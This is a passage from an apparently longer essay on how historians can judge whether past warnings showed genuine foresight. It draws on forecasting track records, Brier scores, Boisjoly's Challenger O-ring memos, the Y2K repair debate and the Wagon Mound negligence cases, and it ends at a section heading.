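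The record of Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, shows why it matters to distinguish foresight from luck. Keohane describes how Roubini told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in 2006 to expect a housing bust, a jump in oil prices and a nasty recession. Some thought he was a crank until it happened. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009 and that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year. Oil ended the year just under $80, and the index at over 1,115.

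Roubini's later mistakes about oil and shares are a good reason to be wary of his next forecast, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a careful person in 2006 could have foreseen the housing bust. That depends on what Roubini and others knew about houses and mortgages at the time.

### Looking only at disasters

Track records can also mislead if people examine them only after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. One forecaster made the best possible use of the evidence, and another always predicted the average. A third, called the extremist, had the same evidence as the first but always added 2.5 to the prediction.

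| Forecaster | Average error over all outcomes | Average error over the largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best use of the evidence | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 to the best prediction | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's errors were about four times as large as the best forecaster's across all outcomes, but the extremist did better than anyone on the largest 5 per cent of outcomes. An inquiry that compared forecasts only after disasters would have trusted the extremist most.

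This also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after extreme events can overstate the probability of those events at little risk. Nobody checks the forecast if the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster looks prescient if it does.

Lerch and colleagues show that sorting the cases by what the forecaster predicted, instead of by what happened, removes the distortion. For a person who predicts disasters, this means finding every disaster they predicted and counting how many occurred. The commission that investigated the L'Aquila earthquake did this on a small scale when it looked for Giuliani's false alarms as well as his supposed success.

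### Forecasting skill that lasts

Some people forecast better than others year after year, but identifying them takes a great many predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They answered 82,361 questions in all and, in the Journal of Accountancy's summary, did no better than monkeys throwing darts.

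Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment*, his notes on Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, that Tetlock's experts narrowly beat a strategy of giving each of three possible outcomes a 33 per cent chance. They also did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Years of experience did not explain the differences among the experts. Those Tetlock called foxes, who had less need to reach a firm conclusion, outperformed those he called hedgehogs. Keohane adds that the experts in most demand made bolder and less accurate predictions, which fits what Denrell and Fang found.

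From 2011, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a tournament to find better methods. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) explains that five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

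(f − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who gives it 60 per cent scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it does not. The scoring penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a forecaster who always predicts a crisis will do badly unless crises are common.

Tetlock helped lead one of the competing programmes, the Good Judgment Project. Each year, its researchers picked the top 2 per cent of their forecasters and called them superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that about 70 per cent of them were still in the top group a year later. Across forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was about 0.65.

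If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent of the superforecasters would have stayed in the top 2 per cent, rather than 70 per cent. The project put them in teams with one another after their first success, which probably helped them, so the 70 per cent doesn't reflect individual talent alone. Still, such a large difference is hard to explain without some lasting skill. The other 30 per cent dropped out of the top group, which shows that luck still plays a part even in a ranking based on many questions.

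This is consistent with Denrell and Fang. They too measured ability by average accuracy over many forecasts, and in the survey where they found successful bold predictions to be a bad sign, some forecasters were consistently better than others. In both cases, the evidence of ability is in a person's full set of predictions rather than in a single spectacular success.

The full set of predictions has to be large, because a good forecaster can easily lose to a worse one over a few questions. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities are typically 20 percentage points away from the true ones and another's are 25 points away. In a simple model of a tournament with 100 questions, the better forecaster has only about a three in four chance of scoring better.

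### People who warn only once

Very few people who object to a strategy have made 100 comparable predictions. Most have objected once or twice. A director who votes against a merger may never see another one, and it may take ten years to find out whether the merger was a mistake. Even then, people may disagree. The organisers of a forecasting tournament, by contrast, can choose questions that will have a clear answer within months.

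One or two results are weak evidence of whether a critic is sound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the warnings of sound critics come true 30 per cent of the time and those of careless critics 15 per cent of the time. A historian starts by thinking the director equally likely to be either kind. If the merger fails as the director predicted, the probability that the director is a sound critic rises to 67 per cent. If the director's only other warning did not come true, it falls to 62 per cent. Both figures are too high if the historian chose the director for having been right, because a few critics in any large group will be right by chance.

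A forecasting record in another field is a poor substitute for one in the field at issue. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections may know nothing about mergers. It would also be strange to discount an engineer's warning for lack of a forecasting record, since the engineer may know exactly why two companies' computer systems will not work together.

Without a track record, most of the evidence has to come from the reasons the critic gave. People could see that one busy jeans factory was a weak basis for a forecast of national inflation without knowing Sohn's earlier rankings. They only had to ask how often a company somewhere in America has more orders than it can fill. A historian can similarly ask whether the director's objection would have applied to most mergers. If it was that mergers usually fail, the director would have raised it against any merger, including the successful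 ones, but if it was that the two companies' warehouses used incompatible stock systems and orders would go missing during the first Christmas season, it would not have applied to most other mergers.

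## Mechanistic specificity, or whether the warning says how the harm would come about

Of the director's two possible objections to the merger, only the one about stock systems has any mechanistic specificity, because it names steps by which the merger could fail. Mechanistic specificity depends only on the text of the warning.

Readers should grade a warning on how specifically it explains the way harm would occur before they consider the outcome, because hindsight can make vague unease look like a specific prediction. The best grader is someone who does not know what happened. Few such people exist for a famous disaster, so a historian who grades a warning about one should quote the sentence that supports each step in the explanation and let others check it.

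### Listing the links

To apply the criterion, list every causal link that the writer named. Then write beside each link an observation that would have contradicted it.

Suppose the director wrote that the stock systems were incompatible, that orders would go missing as a result, and that staff would be too busy at Christmas to trace them. A successful trial transfer of stock records would have contradicted the first claim, a few weeks of combined orders with none lost would have contradicted the second, and the previous December's timesheets might have contradicted the third.

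A link doesn't count if no observation could contradict it. If the director also wrote that the companies' cultures would clash, any quarrel would seem to confirm it, and two years without a quarrel could be explained by saying the clash was still to come. The number of links matters less than how easily people could have checked them, so two that a colleague could test within a week count for more than six that nobody could test.

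### Why luck is a poor explanation for a detailed success

A detailed claim is less likely to prove true than a general one, so its success is harder to attribute to chance. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, each of which can fail in four ways, and all 80 kinds of failure are equally likely. Suppose also that people who understood the machine and people who were guessing were equally likely to predict that it would break down. If it does, and someone predicted only that it would break down, we can't tell from the prediction whether they understood the machine or were guessing.

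Now suppose the writer also named the part and the way it would fail, and was right. A guesser would manage this one time in 80. Say that someone who understood the machine would manage it half the time. The detail then multiplies the odds that the writer understood the machine by

0.5 / (1/80) = 40

A historian who had put the chance of this at 10 per cent should raise it to 82.

The figure depends on how many attempts the writer made. A guesser who had sent 40 memos, each naming a different kind of failure, would have had an even chance of including the right one, and the detail would be worthless as evidence. It would also be much weaker evidence if one part caused most breakdowns, because anybody could have named that part.

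Being detailed is different from being bold. Overconfidence was enough to make Denrell and Fang's rash forecasters predict an extreme number, but it does not help anyone pick the right part out of 20.

### Mechanism and vivid detail

The same arithmetic makes a detailed warning less likely to come true in full, but people often judge it more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. Two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone:

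P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

One group of students estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. Another group estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The first event includes the second, yet the average estimates were 2.2 per cent for any flood and 3.1 per cent for one caused by an earthquake. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. They gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than other forecasters gave to a break in relations for any reason.

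In both cases, the added detail was a cause. This complicates the criterion because a mechanism can make a warning more persuasive without good reason. It makes the warning easier to check and its success harder to explain by luck, but it does not make the harm more likely.

A warning should get no credit for details that are not causal. One way to identify them is to remove them and check whether the explanation still holds. Suppose someone warns that a ferry will sink on a foggy November night while the band is playing, because the crew sails with the bow doors open and water on the car deck will run to one side. The warning would explain the sinking just as well without the fog, the month and the band, but not without the open doors, which let the water in.

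### Two older standards

Historians of ideas face a similar problem when someone claims that an earlier writer had already made a famous discovery. In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished an anticipation, which overlaps substantially with the later idea, from an adumbration, which only vaguely foreshadows it and draws out practically none of its specific implications. He called the determined search for such foreshadowings "adumbrationism". Readers who already know the later idea can easily see it in an old sentence, even if the sentence's author would not have recognised it.

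Merton's distinction suggests checking whether the writer went on to say what to inspect or change. Someone who understood how the harm would arise would usually have done so, but someone with only a vague unease would have had nothing to add.

American patent courts apply a stricter standard. A patent is invalid if an earlier publication disclosed the invention. To count as disclosure, the publication must have described every element of the invention and enabled a skilled reader to make it without undue experimentation.

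The Supreme Court also considered accidental anticipation in *Tilghman v. Proctor*, in its 1880 term. Richard Tilghman had patented a way of splitting fats into fatty acids and glycerine with very hot water under pressure. His opponents argued that the tallow used to grease the piston of an earlier steam engine might have turned into fatty acids too. The court held that this did not matter, because nobody at the time had understood what was happening or learned from it how to make the acids. Later courts have been less generous to inventors. In *Schering v. Geneva* (2003), a federal appeals court held that an earlier disclosure can defeat a patent even if nobody recognised the result, as long as the result was inevitable.

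Patent law's enablement standard carries over to warnings better than its rules on accidents do, because patent judges are deciding who may own an invention rather than who understood it. A specific warning should enable a competent reader to find the danger, so that an engineer inspecting the machine would know where to look.

### Boisjoly's memo

The warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 are a good case for the link-listing test because several survive in writing. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built from stacked segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each "field joint" between segments. At ignition, the pressure inside the rocket opened a gap in the joint, and the rings had to fill it within a fraction of a second to keep the burning gas in.

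In June 1985, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, inspected a nozzle joint from an April flight. Nozzle joints had a different design from field joints. The primary ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded the secondary ring. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduces a memo that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company, sent to the vice president of engineering on 31 July. He wrote that the same thing could happen in a field joint. It would then be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap. The result would be "loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team to solve the problem.

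This warning is very specific by the standards above, and it takes up less than a page. Boisjoly named the type of joint, the ring that would fail and why. He didn't explain how escaping gas would destroy the shuttle, but no rocket engineer would have needed him to.

People at NASA could dispute individual links, which is a sign that the links made definite claims. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident why the nozzle joint's failure had not led him to place the same restriction on the field joints. NASA had tested the nozzle joint for leaks at a pressure so low that putty could hide an unsealed ring, but it already tested the field joints at twice that pressure.

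Boisjoly's memo warned about every launch until someone fixed the joints. It did not mention temperature, so anyone who cites it as a warning about cold weather is reading the outcome into it.

The most alarming document in the file was less specific. In October 1985 another Thiokol engineer, Bob Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" The Presidential Commission quotes him complaining that colleagues were delaying the seal team, which was producing more paper than data. The report is good evidence that the company was handling the problem badly, but it doesn't explain how a seal would fail.

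### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C) at launch. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or above. This was the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when gas had got past the primary ring in two field joints.

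Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that cold would make the rings harder and the grease around them thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. He compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The secondary ring could act as a backup for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but it would become unreliable after that because the joint would have opened further.

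He gave this account after the disaster, when he could have remembered the argument as better than it was. But Thiokol had faxed its charts to NASA before the launch, and Mulloy, who had disagreed with the recommendation, described the engineers' argument in much the same way. The argument had the following links.

| Link | July 1985 memo | January 1986 teleconference | Observation that would have contradicted it |
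|---|---|---|---|
| Cold makes the O-rings slower to spring back | No | Yes | Cold rings recover as fast as warm ones in a bench test |
| The primary ring fails to seal in time | Yes, because one had failed in a nozzle joint | Yes, because of the cold | No gas passes the primary ring when a rocket fires in the cold |
| The gap opens too fast for the secondary ring to take over | Yes | Yes | The secondary ring stays in contact as the gap opens |

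Some of these observations were already available, and they did not all favour the engineers. Thiokol's bench tests in early 1985 strongly supported the engineers' case. The company squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, then drew the plates apart to imitate the opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. But the rings had held when Thiokol fired four rockets on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 50°F. Mulloy also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although they used a test device rather than a real joint.

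During the teleconference, someone pointed out that gas had also passed a primary ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the colder launch was far worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, but he knew that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then met privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission concluded that the cold rings had probably failed to follow the opening gap.

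Thiokol had known about the link with cold for almost a year. In February 1985 it told NASA that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past the rings, and it called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". So people may describe specifically how a harm could arise and still judge the risk worth taking. Their description is still evidence of foreseeability, because it shows that they could work out the mechanism from the information they had, but it doesn't establish how probable they should have thought the harm was.

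### How strong was the evidence?

Writers on Challenger disagree about that probability. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) concluded that NASA's managers had made a disastrous mistake rather than broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's summary of her research, the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, the engineers did not have enough data to change the managers' minds.

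Tufte (1997), in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, blamed the way the engineers presented their evidence. He thought that they had the right theory but that none of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight. They had left out the flights without damage, which were needed to see whether temperature mattered. He drew the missing graph, marked the forecast temperature far below that of any earlier launch, and claimed that nobody who saw the graph would have dared to launch.

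The Presidential Commission had already made the same comparison in numbers. Three of the 20 earlier flights with O-rings at 66°F or above had damage to the rings in their field joints, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300.

That figure overstates the case a little, since the Commission knew the outcome when it chose where to divide the flights. Damage had also become more common after NASA raised the pressure in its leak tests. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a set of course notes, similarly criticizes Tufte's graph for relying on very few points to show a pattern. The graph could also predict only damage, and all seven damaged flights had landed safely.

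Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, replied that the engineers could not have drawn the graph. The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two flights, the ones at 53 and 75°F. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches, along with other data, and had received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because the rings warm up slowly. On the launch where the rings were at 53°F, the air was at 64°F. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing the two kinds of temperature on one axis and measuring the wrong kind of damage on the other. His index combined several kinds of damage, but the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past a ring that had not yet sealed.

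Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, so his word on what the engineers lacked deserves some caution. But he and his co-authors also admit, to their own side's disadvantage, that two flights and a theory about cold rubber were "not in and of itself a very strong argument" that the cold launch would go worse. In their view, the recommendation rested on a cautious rule against flying far outside the conditions in which the shuttle had already flown.

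Tufte's graph is therefore an unfair criticism of the engineers but useful evidence about NASA. The agency could have found out the temperature at each of its launches, and a careful person there would have wanted to know after reading Thiokol's bench results. The dispute also doesn't affect how specific the warning was, because Vaughan, Tufte and Boisjoly disagree about how well the engineers had supported their argument, not about what it was.

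### Judgement without an explanation

The criterion seems to favour engineers and people who write long documents. Some people judge a danger correctly without being able to explain it. In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He could not explain the danger and attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, so his warning would score zero on the link-listing test.

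A warning does not have to be long to meet this criterion, because only causal links count, and Boisjoly stated his in a couple of sentences. A long report that lists 30 dangers may score worse, because one of them was likely to occur by chance. The criterion does not require figures either. Boisjoly could describe each step from the cold to the leak even though he could not quantify his concern.

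The lieutenant is a harder case. The best reply is that the criterion applies to what a text shows rather than what its author knew, and that intuition needs a different kind of support. In a 2009 paper, Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, set out the conditions for trusting it. The environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and the person needs long practice with clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions. Someone who decides on one merger in a career meets neither, so an unexplained objection to a merger has little support.

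Someone who gives a vague warning may also be able to explain it when asked. When Klein questioned the lieutenant, he learned that the fire had not responded to water as a kitchen fire should, and that the living room had been too hot and too quiet. Each of these would count as a clue that the fire was somewhere else. We know of them only because Klein asked, and a historian who finds a vague warning in an archive usually can't question its author. The historian should therefore treat the missing mechanism as missing evidence, not as proof that the author was guessing.

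## Conditional predictions and the comparison with what would have happened anyway

A warning can describe exactly how a harm will come about and still give no reason to decide differently, because the harm may be coming anyway. The director who opposed the merger could have written any of these sentences:

- The company will lose money next year.
- The company will lose money next year if it merges.
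- Merging makes it more likely that the company will lose money next year.

The first sentence gives the board no reason to prefer either choice. The second is also true of a company that will lose money whatever it does, so it isn't enough for an objection, even though it sounds like one. An objection has to compare merging with not merging, because the board is choosing between them, and only the third sentence does that.

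People often predict only what will happen if a plan goes ahead, when they mean that the result will be worse than the alternative. Boisjoly's memo did not explain that astronauts would be safer if the shuttle stayed on the ground until engineers fixed the joints, because this was obvious. The alternative to a merger is less obvious. The company might carry on as before, find another partner or go bankrupt, and it is hard to assess a director's objection without knowing which of these the director expected.

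### The size of the difference

If A is the decision and Y is the harm, the third sentence claims that this difference is greater than zero:

P(Y given do(A)) − P(Y given do(not-A))

Here "do(A)" means that somebody brings A about. The chance of Y if somebody brings A about can be quite different from the ordinary conditional probability, P(Y given A), which is the chance of Y once we learn that A has happened. For example, if struggling companies merge more often than healthy ones, companies that merge will lose money more often than those that don't, even if merging does them no harm.

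Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, have the same problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* includes the example of a bet on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. A high price would not necessarily mean that electing her would cause an attack, because voters might have been more likely to choose her if the world was already becoming more dangerous. The blogger Dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that such markets supply only conditional probabilities. The same is true of a critic's statistics about how often past mergers failed.

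Suppose the company has a 70 per cent chance of losing money if it merges and a 60 per cent chance if it does not. It merges and loses money. The loss was likely either way, even though it seems to prove the director right.

We can calculate how likely it is that the merger made the difference, at least within limits. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines this as the probability of necessity, the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. The formulas in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) give

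lowest value: 1 − 0.6/0.7 = 0.14

highest value: 0.4/0.7 = 0.57

Of 100 such companies, 70 would lose money after merging and 60 would lose money without merging. If merging never prevents a loss, the 60 are all among the 70, and merging made the difference for ten of the 70, or 14 per cent. But merging might prevent losses at some companies and cause them at others. At most, all 40 companies that would have been safe without merging are among the 70, so merging made the difference for 57 per cent of them. We can't determine the true share within this range from these figures alone.

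The loss is also weak evidence that the director was right about the risk. If a historian thought merging was as likely to have raised the chance of a loss from 60 to 70 per cent as to have left it at 60, the loss should raise the historian's confidence that the director was right from 50 per cent to only 54.

The merger may still have been a mistake. If the loss was £5 million, an extra ten percentage points of risk cost £500,000 on average, which could be more than the company stood to gain. Whether the merger was a mistake doesn't depend on the loss having happened.

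### When the condition never holds

If the board takes the director's advice and does not merge, the director's prediction about what would follow a merger is neither right nor wrong. Conditional prediction markets cancel a bet when its condition isn't met. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, for example, someone pays $0.12 for a contract on what Dynomight will do after giving up anonymity, and gets the $0.12 back if Dynomight stays anonymous. A historian should likewise leave the prediction out of the director's record of hits and misses, but can still check any step in the director's reasoning that did not depend on the merger, such as whether the two stock systems were incompatible.

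The condition may also be outside the decision maker's control, as when someone supports a voluntary scaling policy on the condition that regulation will follow.

Some forecasters make several predictions, each with its own condition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, predicts global temperatures under various emissions scenarios. Only the prediction whose condition came about can count for or against the forecaster, and its success doesn't show that the others were correct. This matters for objections because an objection to a plan depends on two predictions, one about what will happen if the plan goes ahead and one about what will happen if it doesn't, and events can test only one of them.

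One check on a forecast for the untested branch does not require knowing the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes sets of questions that ask for the chance of an event overall, the chance if a second event happens, and the chance if it does not. The overall figure has to lie between the other two. If the director put the chance of a loss at 70 per cent with the merger, 60 per cent without it, and 80 per cent overall, at least one of the three figures was wrong.

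Other forecasters list several outcomes and say how likely each one is. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, did this for the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that they would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls giving university staff his forecast in July 1998.

| Outcome | Probability |
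|---|---|
| Serious disruption across Britain | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption, such as local utility failures | 15% |
| Disruption in Britain caused by business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

The last outcome was the closest to what happened. The fair approach is to score all four figures together, since an admirer could quote only the 20 per cent and a critic only the 60. The Brier score does this by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the result, which gives Anderson 1.03. Giving each outcome 25 per cent would have earned a better (lower) score of 0.75. One bad score is little evidence about his judgement, but this forecast can't be cited as a success.

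### Warnings that prevent the harm

Unlike earthquakes, computer failures can depend on what people expect. Suppose a company will repair its computers if it thinks they have at least a 50 per cent chance of failing, and repairs cut that chance from 80 per cent to 5 per cent. No single forecast is then correct. If an adviser forecasts 80 per cent, the company makes the repairs and the chance falls to 5 per cent, but if the adviser forecasts 5 per cent, the company does nothing and the chance stays at 80 per cent.

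*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma and proposes solving it with a conditional forecast. The adviser can say "80 per cent if you do nothing, 5 per cent if you make the repairs", and both figures are correct whatever the company does. But if the warning persuades the company to make the repairs, nobody will see what would have happened without them.

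People argued about Y2K for this reason. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) turned the argument into a fable in *The last word on Y2K*, about a German town that paid a great deal for rat preventers as the year 1000 approached. No rats came, and the city fathers demanded to know what they had paid for.

### Were the Y2K repairs needed?

The world spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion preparing for Y2K. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed hundreds of faults, none of which had caused serious disruption, and judged that the $100 billion America spent had been necessary. The economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He thought that outside critical systems it would usually have been better to "fix on failure", which means repairing faults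 only once they appear. He had already argued this in 1999, before the outcome was known.

A quiet New Year in 2000 was to be expected whether the Y2K repairs had prevented serious failures or had been unnecessary. Quiggin observes that people who recommended repairs took little personal risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong.

Some engineers had tested what would happen without repairs by setting clocks forward. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how Chrysler set an assembly plant's clocks to 31 December 1999 and found that the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut down in a similar test. Martyn Thomas had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte & Touche, so he had a stake in the answer, but these tests are good evidence that some unrepaired systems would have failed. They are weaker evidence about how much harm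 would have followed, since staff can open a jammed gate by hand.

Quiggin's main evidence comes from countries that did less to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, yet Italy had no serious trouble. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that suppliers released software patches worldwide, so those who prepared also protected those who didn't. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, adds that late starters could do the same work more cheaply, because the price of repairing a line of code on a large business computer had fallen from a dollar or two to a few cents.

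Italy had done some work too. Thomas cites figures from the Center that put spending at about $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States. But the figures appear to cover only 1999, in which case they leave out much of what the Americans had already spent. Quiggin also has a fair reply to the point about patches: Australia could have waited for them too.

The year 1999 was another test because the consultants Gartner Group had estimated that about a third of Y2K failures would occur then, as computers began to process dates in 2000. Quiggin heard of no failures in critical systems and inferred that there would be none in 2000, even without further repairs. Using early results this way was sensible, but many organisations had already repaired their systems by then. The best evidence for his view is that poorly prepared organisations also began their 2000 financial year without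 serious trouble.

Anderson examined the systems at his own university and published the results three weeks before the new year. None of the faulty systems that nobody could patch would have caused a catastrophe. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing. But he excluded the systems that manufacturers had patched in time, including all the major capital equipment with Y2K faults, and those patches were part of the worldwide repair effort. His audit is therefore better support for leaving small organisations to cope by themselves than for leaving manufacturers to do nothing.

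The two sides were partly arguing about different decisions. The clock tests support repairing systems that had to work without interruption before they failed, while the audit and the experience of unprepared small businesses support fixing most other things after they failed. The right decision also changed as people learned more. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests near the end of 1999 suggested 0.001 per cent. A careful manager could therefore have paid to check these chips in 1998 and refused a year later.

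Nobody seems to have settled how much of the Y2K spending was worthwhile. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* reports that the Senate committee avoided a deep inquiry and that no agency has examined the question since. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that, 25 years later, hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### Warnings that cause the harm

A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1999 Anderson worried that fear of Y2K might cause a shortage of medicines. One medical practice had begun giving most of its vulnerable patients 90 days' supply instead of 30, and if every practice had done the same, supplies would soon have run out. Anyone who had predicted a shortage would then have seemed right, even if every computer in the supply chain had worked.

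The shortage never came, but the International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day. Hasty repairs also did damage. Thomas notes that a faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

In these cases, the historian has to ask what would have happened if nobody had given the warning. If customers empty a sound bank because someone predicted its collapse, the collapse is not evidence that the bank was badly run. A warning about the panic itself is different. Anderson had explained how stockpiling could produce a shortage, so a shortage of that kind would have been evidence that he understood the danger.

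### Checking what did not happen

A historical event happens only once, so we can watch the company merge or stay independent, but not both. Claims about the outcome we didn't see therefore involve some speculation, which is why the calculation above produced a range rather than a single figure. The same limit applies to people who defend a decision by saying that the harm would have come anyway. Both sides can still check parts of their claims.

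Rivals' plans help show what would have happened anyway when somebody else might have caused the same harm. If a critic blames OpenAI for an AI race, for example, it matters what other laboratories were already planning in 2015. Budgets, contracts and hiring records are better evidence than announcements, and they should date from before the decision, since rivals may have made later plans in response to it.

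Comparable cases can show what happened to people who chose differently. The cases have to be alike in other respects, and the decision must not have affected them too, which is the difficulty with comparing Italy and the United States. Intermediate steps can show whether the harm was developing as the warner expected or had begun before the decision.

One of Anderson's recollections shows how far such checks can go. In 1986 he worked for a bank that was installing new accounting software. His manager noticed that the software stored years as two digits and warned that it would begin to fail in 1999, starting with 180-day deposits. The board had approved the plan and would not tolerate opposition, and the manager resigned. The bank eventually spent a great deal of money on the problem.

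The warning seems to have been excellent, but two-digit years were common, so another product might have had the same fault. Suppliers' manuals from 1986 could show whether the bank had a better choice, and the repair bills of banks that bought other software could show how much that choice would have saved. Anderson also mentions that the supplier later produced a version that could handle the year 2000, but the bank couldn't install it without removing most of the thousands of changes it had made to the original. This complicates the manager's case, because a bank that bought the same software and didn't modify it might have avoided most of the expense.

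## Whether the harm came by the stated route, and what negligence law requires

Harm that follows a warning seldom happens exactly as the warner described. The third criterion, match of routes, compares the stated route with the actual one, but it is hard to decide how close the two must be. Courts have long faced a similar question, because carelessness often causes accidents whose exact form nobody would have expected.

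### Two lawsuits over one fire

Early on 30 October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away, where Morts Dock was welding as it refitted a ship. The works manager stopped the welding, asked the manager of the oil company's wharf for advice, and decided it was safe to continue. Two days after the spill, molten metal set light to cotton waste floating on the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

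Morts Dock sued the ship's charterer in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *Wagon Mound No. 1*. The trial judge found that the charterer could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Morts Dock had argued at trial that the spill must have been petrol, because it had caught fire.

Under a rule dating from 1921, this would not have mattered, because a careless person was liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that rule and held that a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. "After the event even a fool is wise," said Viscount Simonds, who delivered the judgment. The oil had also congealed on Morts Dock's slipways, but liability for that minor harm could not make the charterer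 liable for the fire.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co.* (1966), or *Wagon Mound No. 2*, the trial judge had found that the ship's officers would have thought the oil very difficult, but not impossible, to light on water. The Privy Council held that a reasonable engineer would not ignore even a remote risk if it was real and cost nothing to remove. Stopping the spill would have saved the charterer money and kept it within the law. In the Hand formula, the burden B was zero or less, so a small probability P was enough.

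The fire was no more foreseeable in the second case than in the first, but the evidence differed because the claimants were in different positions. If Morts Dock had argued that the ship's engineers should have foreseen the fire, the charterer could have replied that Morts Dock's own manager, who had restarted the welding, should have foreseen it too. That reply could have defeated the claim, because in New South Wales at that time, claimants whose own carelessness had contributed to the damage could recover nothing.

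The works manager had stopped the welding because he was afraid of a fire, and when he restarted it he ordered precautions to keep flammable material from falling into the oil. He had the best claim to have foreseen the fire, but his employer had good reason not to say so. A historian who read only the first judgment would therefore conclude that nobody could have foreseen it. When a court finds that a harm was unforeseeable, historians should check what evidence each side had an interest in leaving out.

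### The kind of harm and the manner of it

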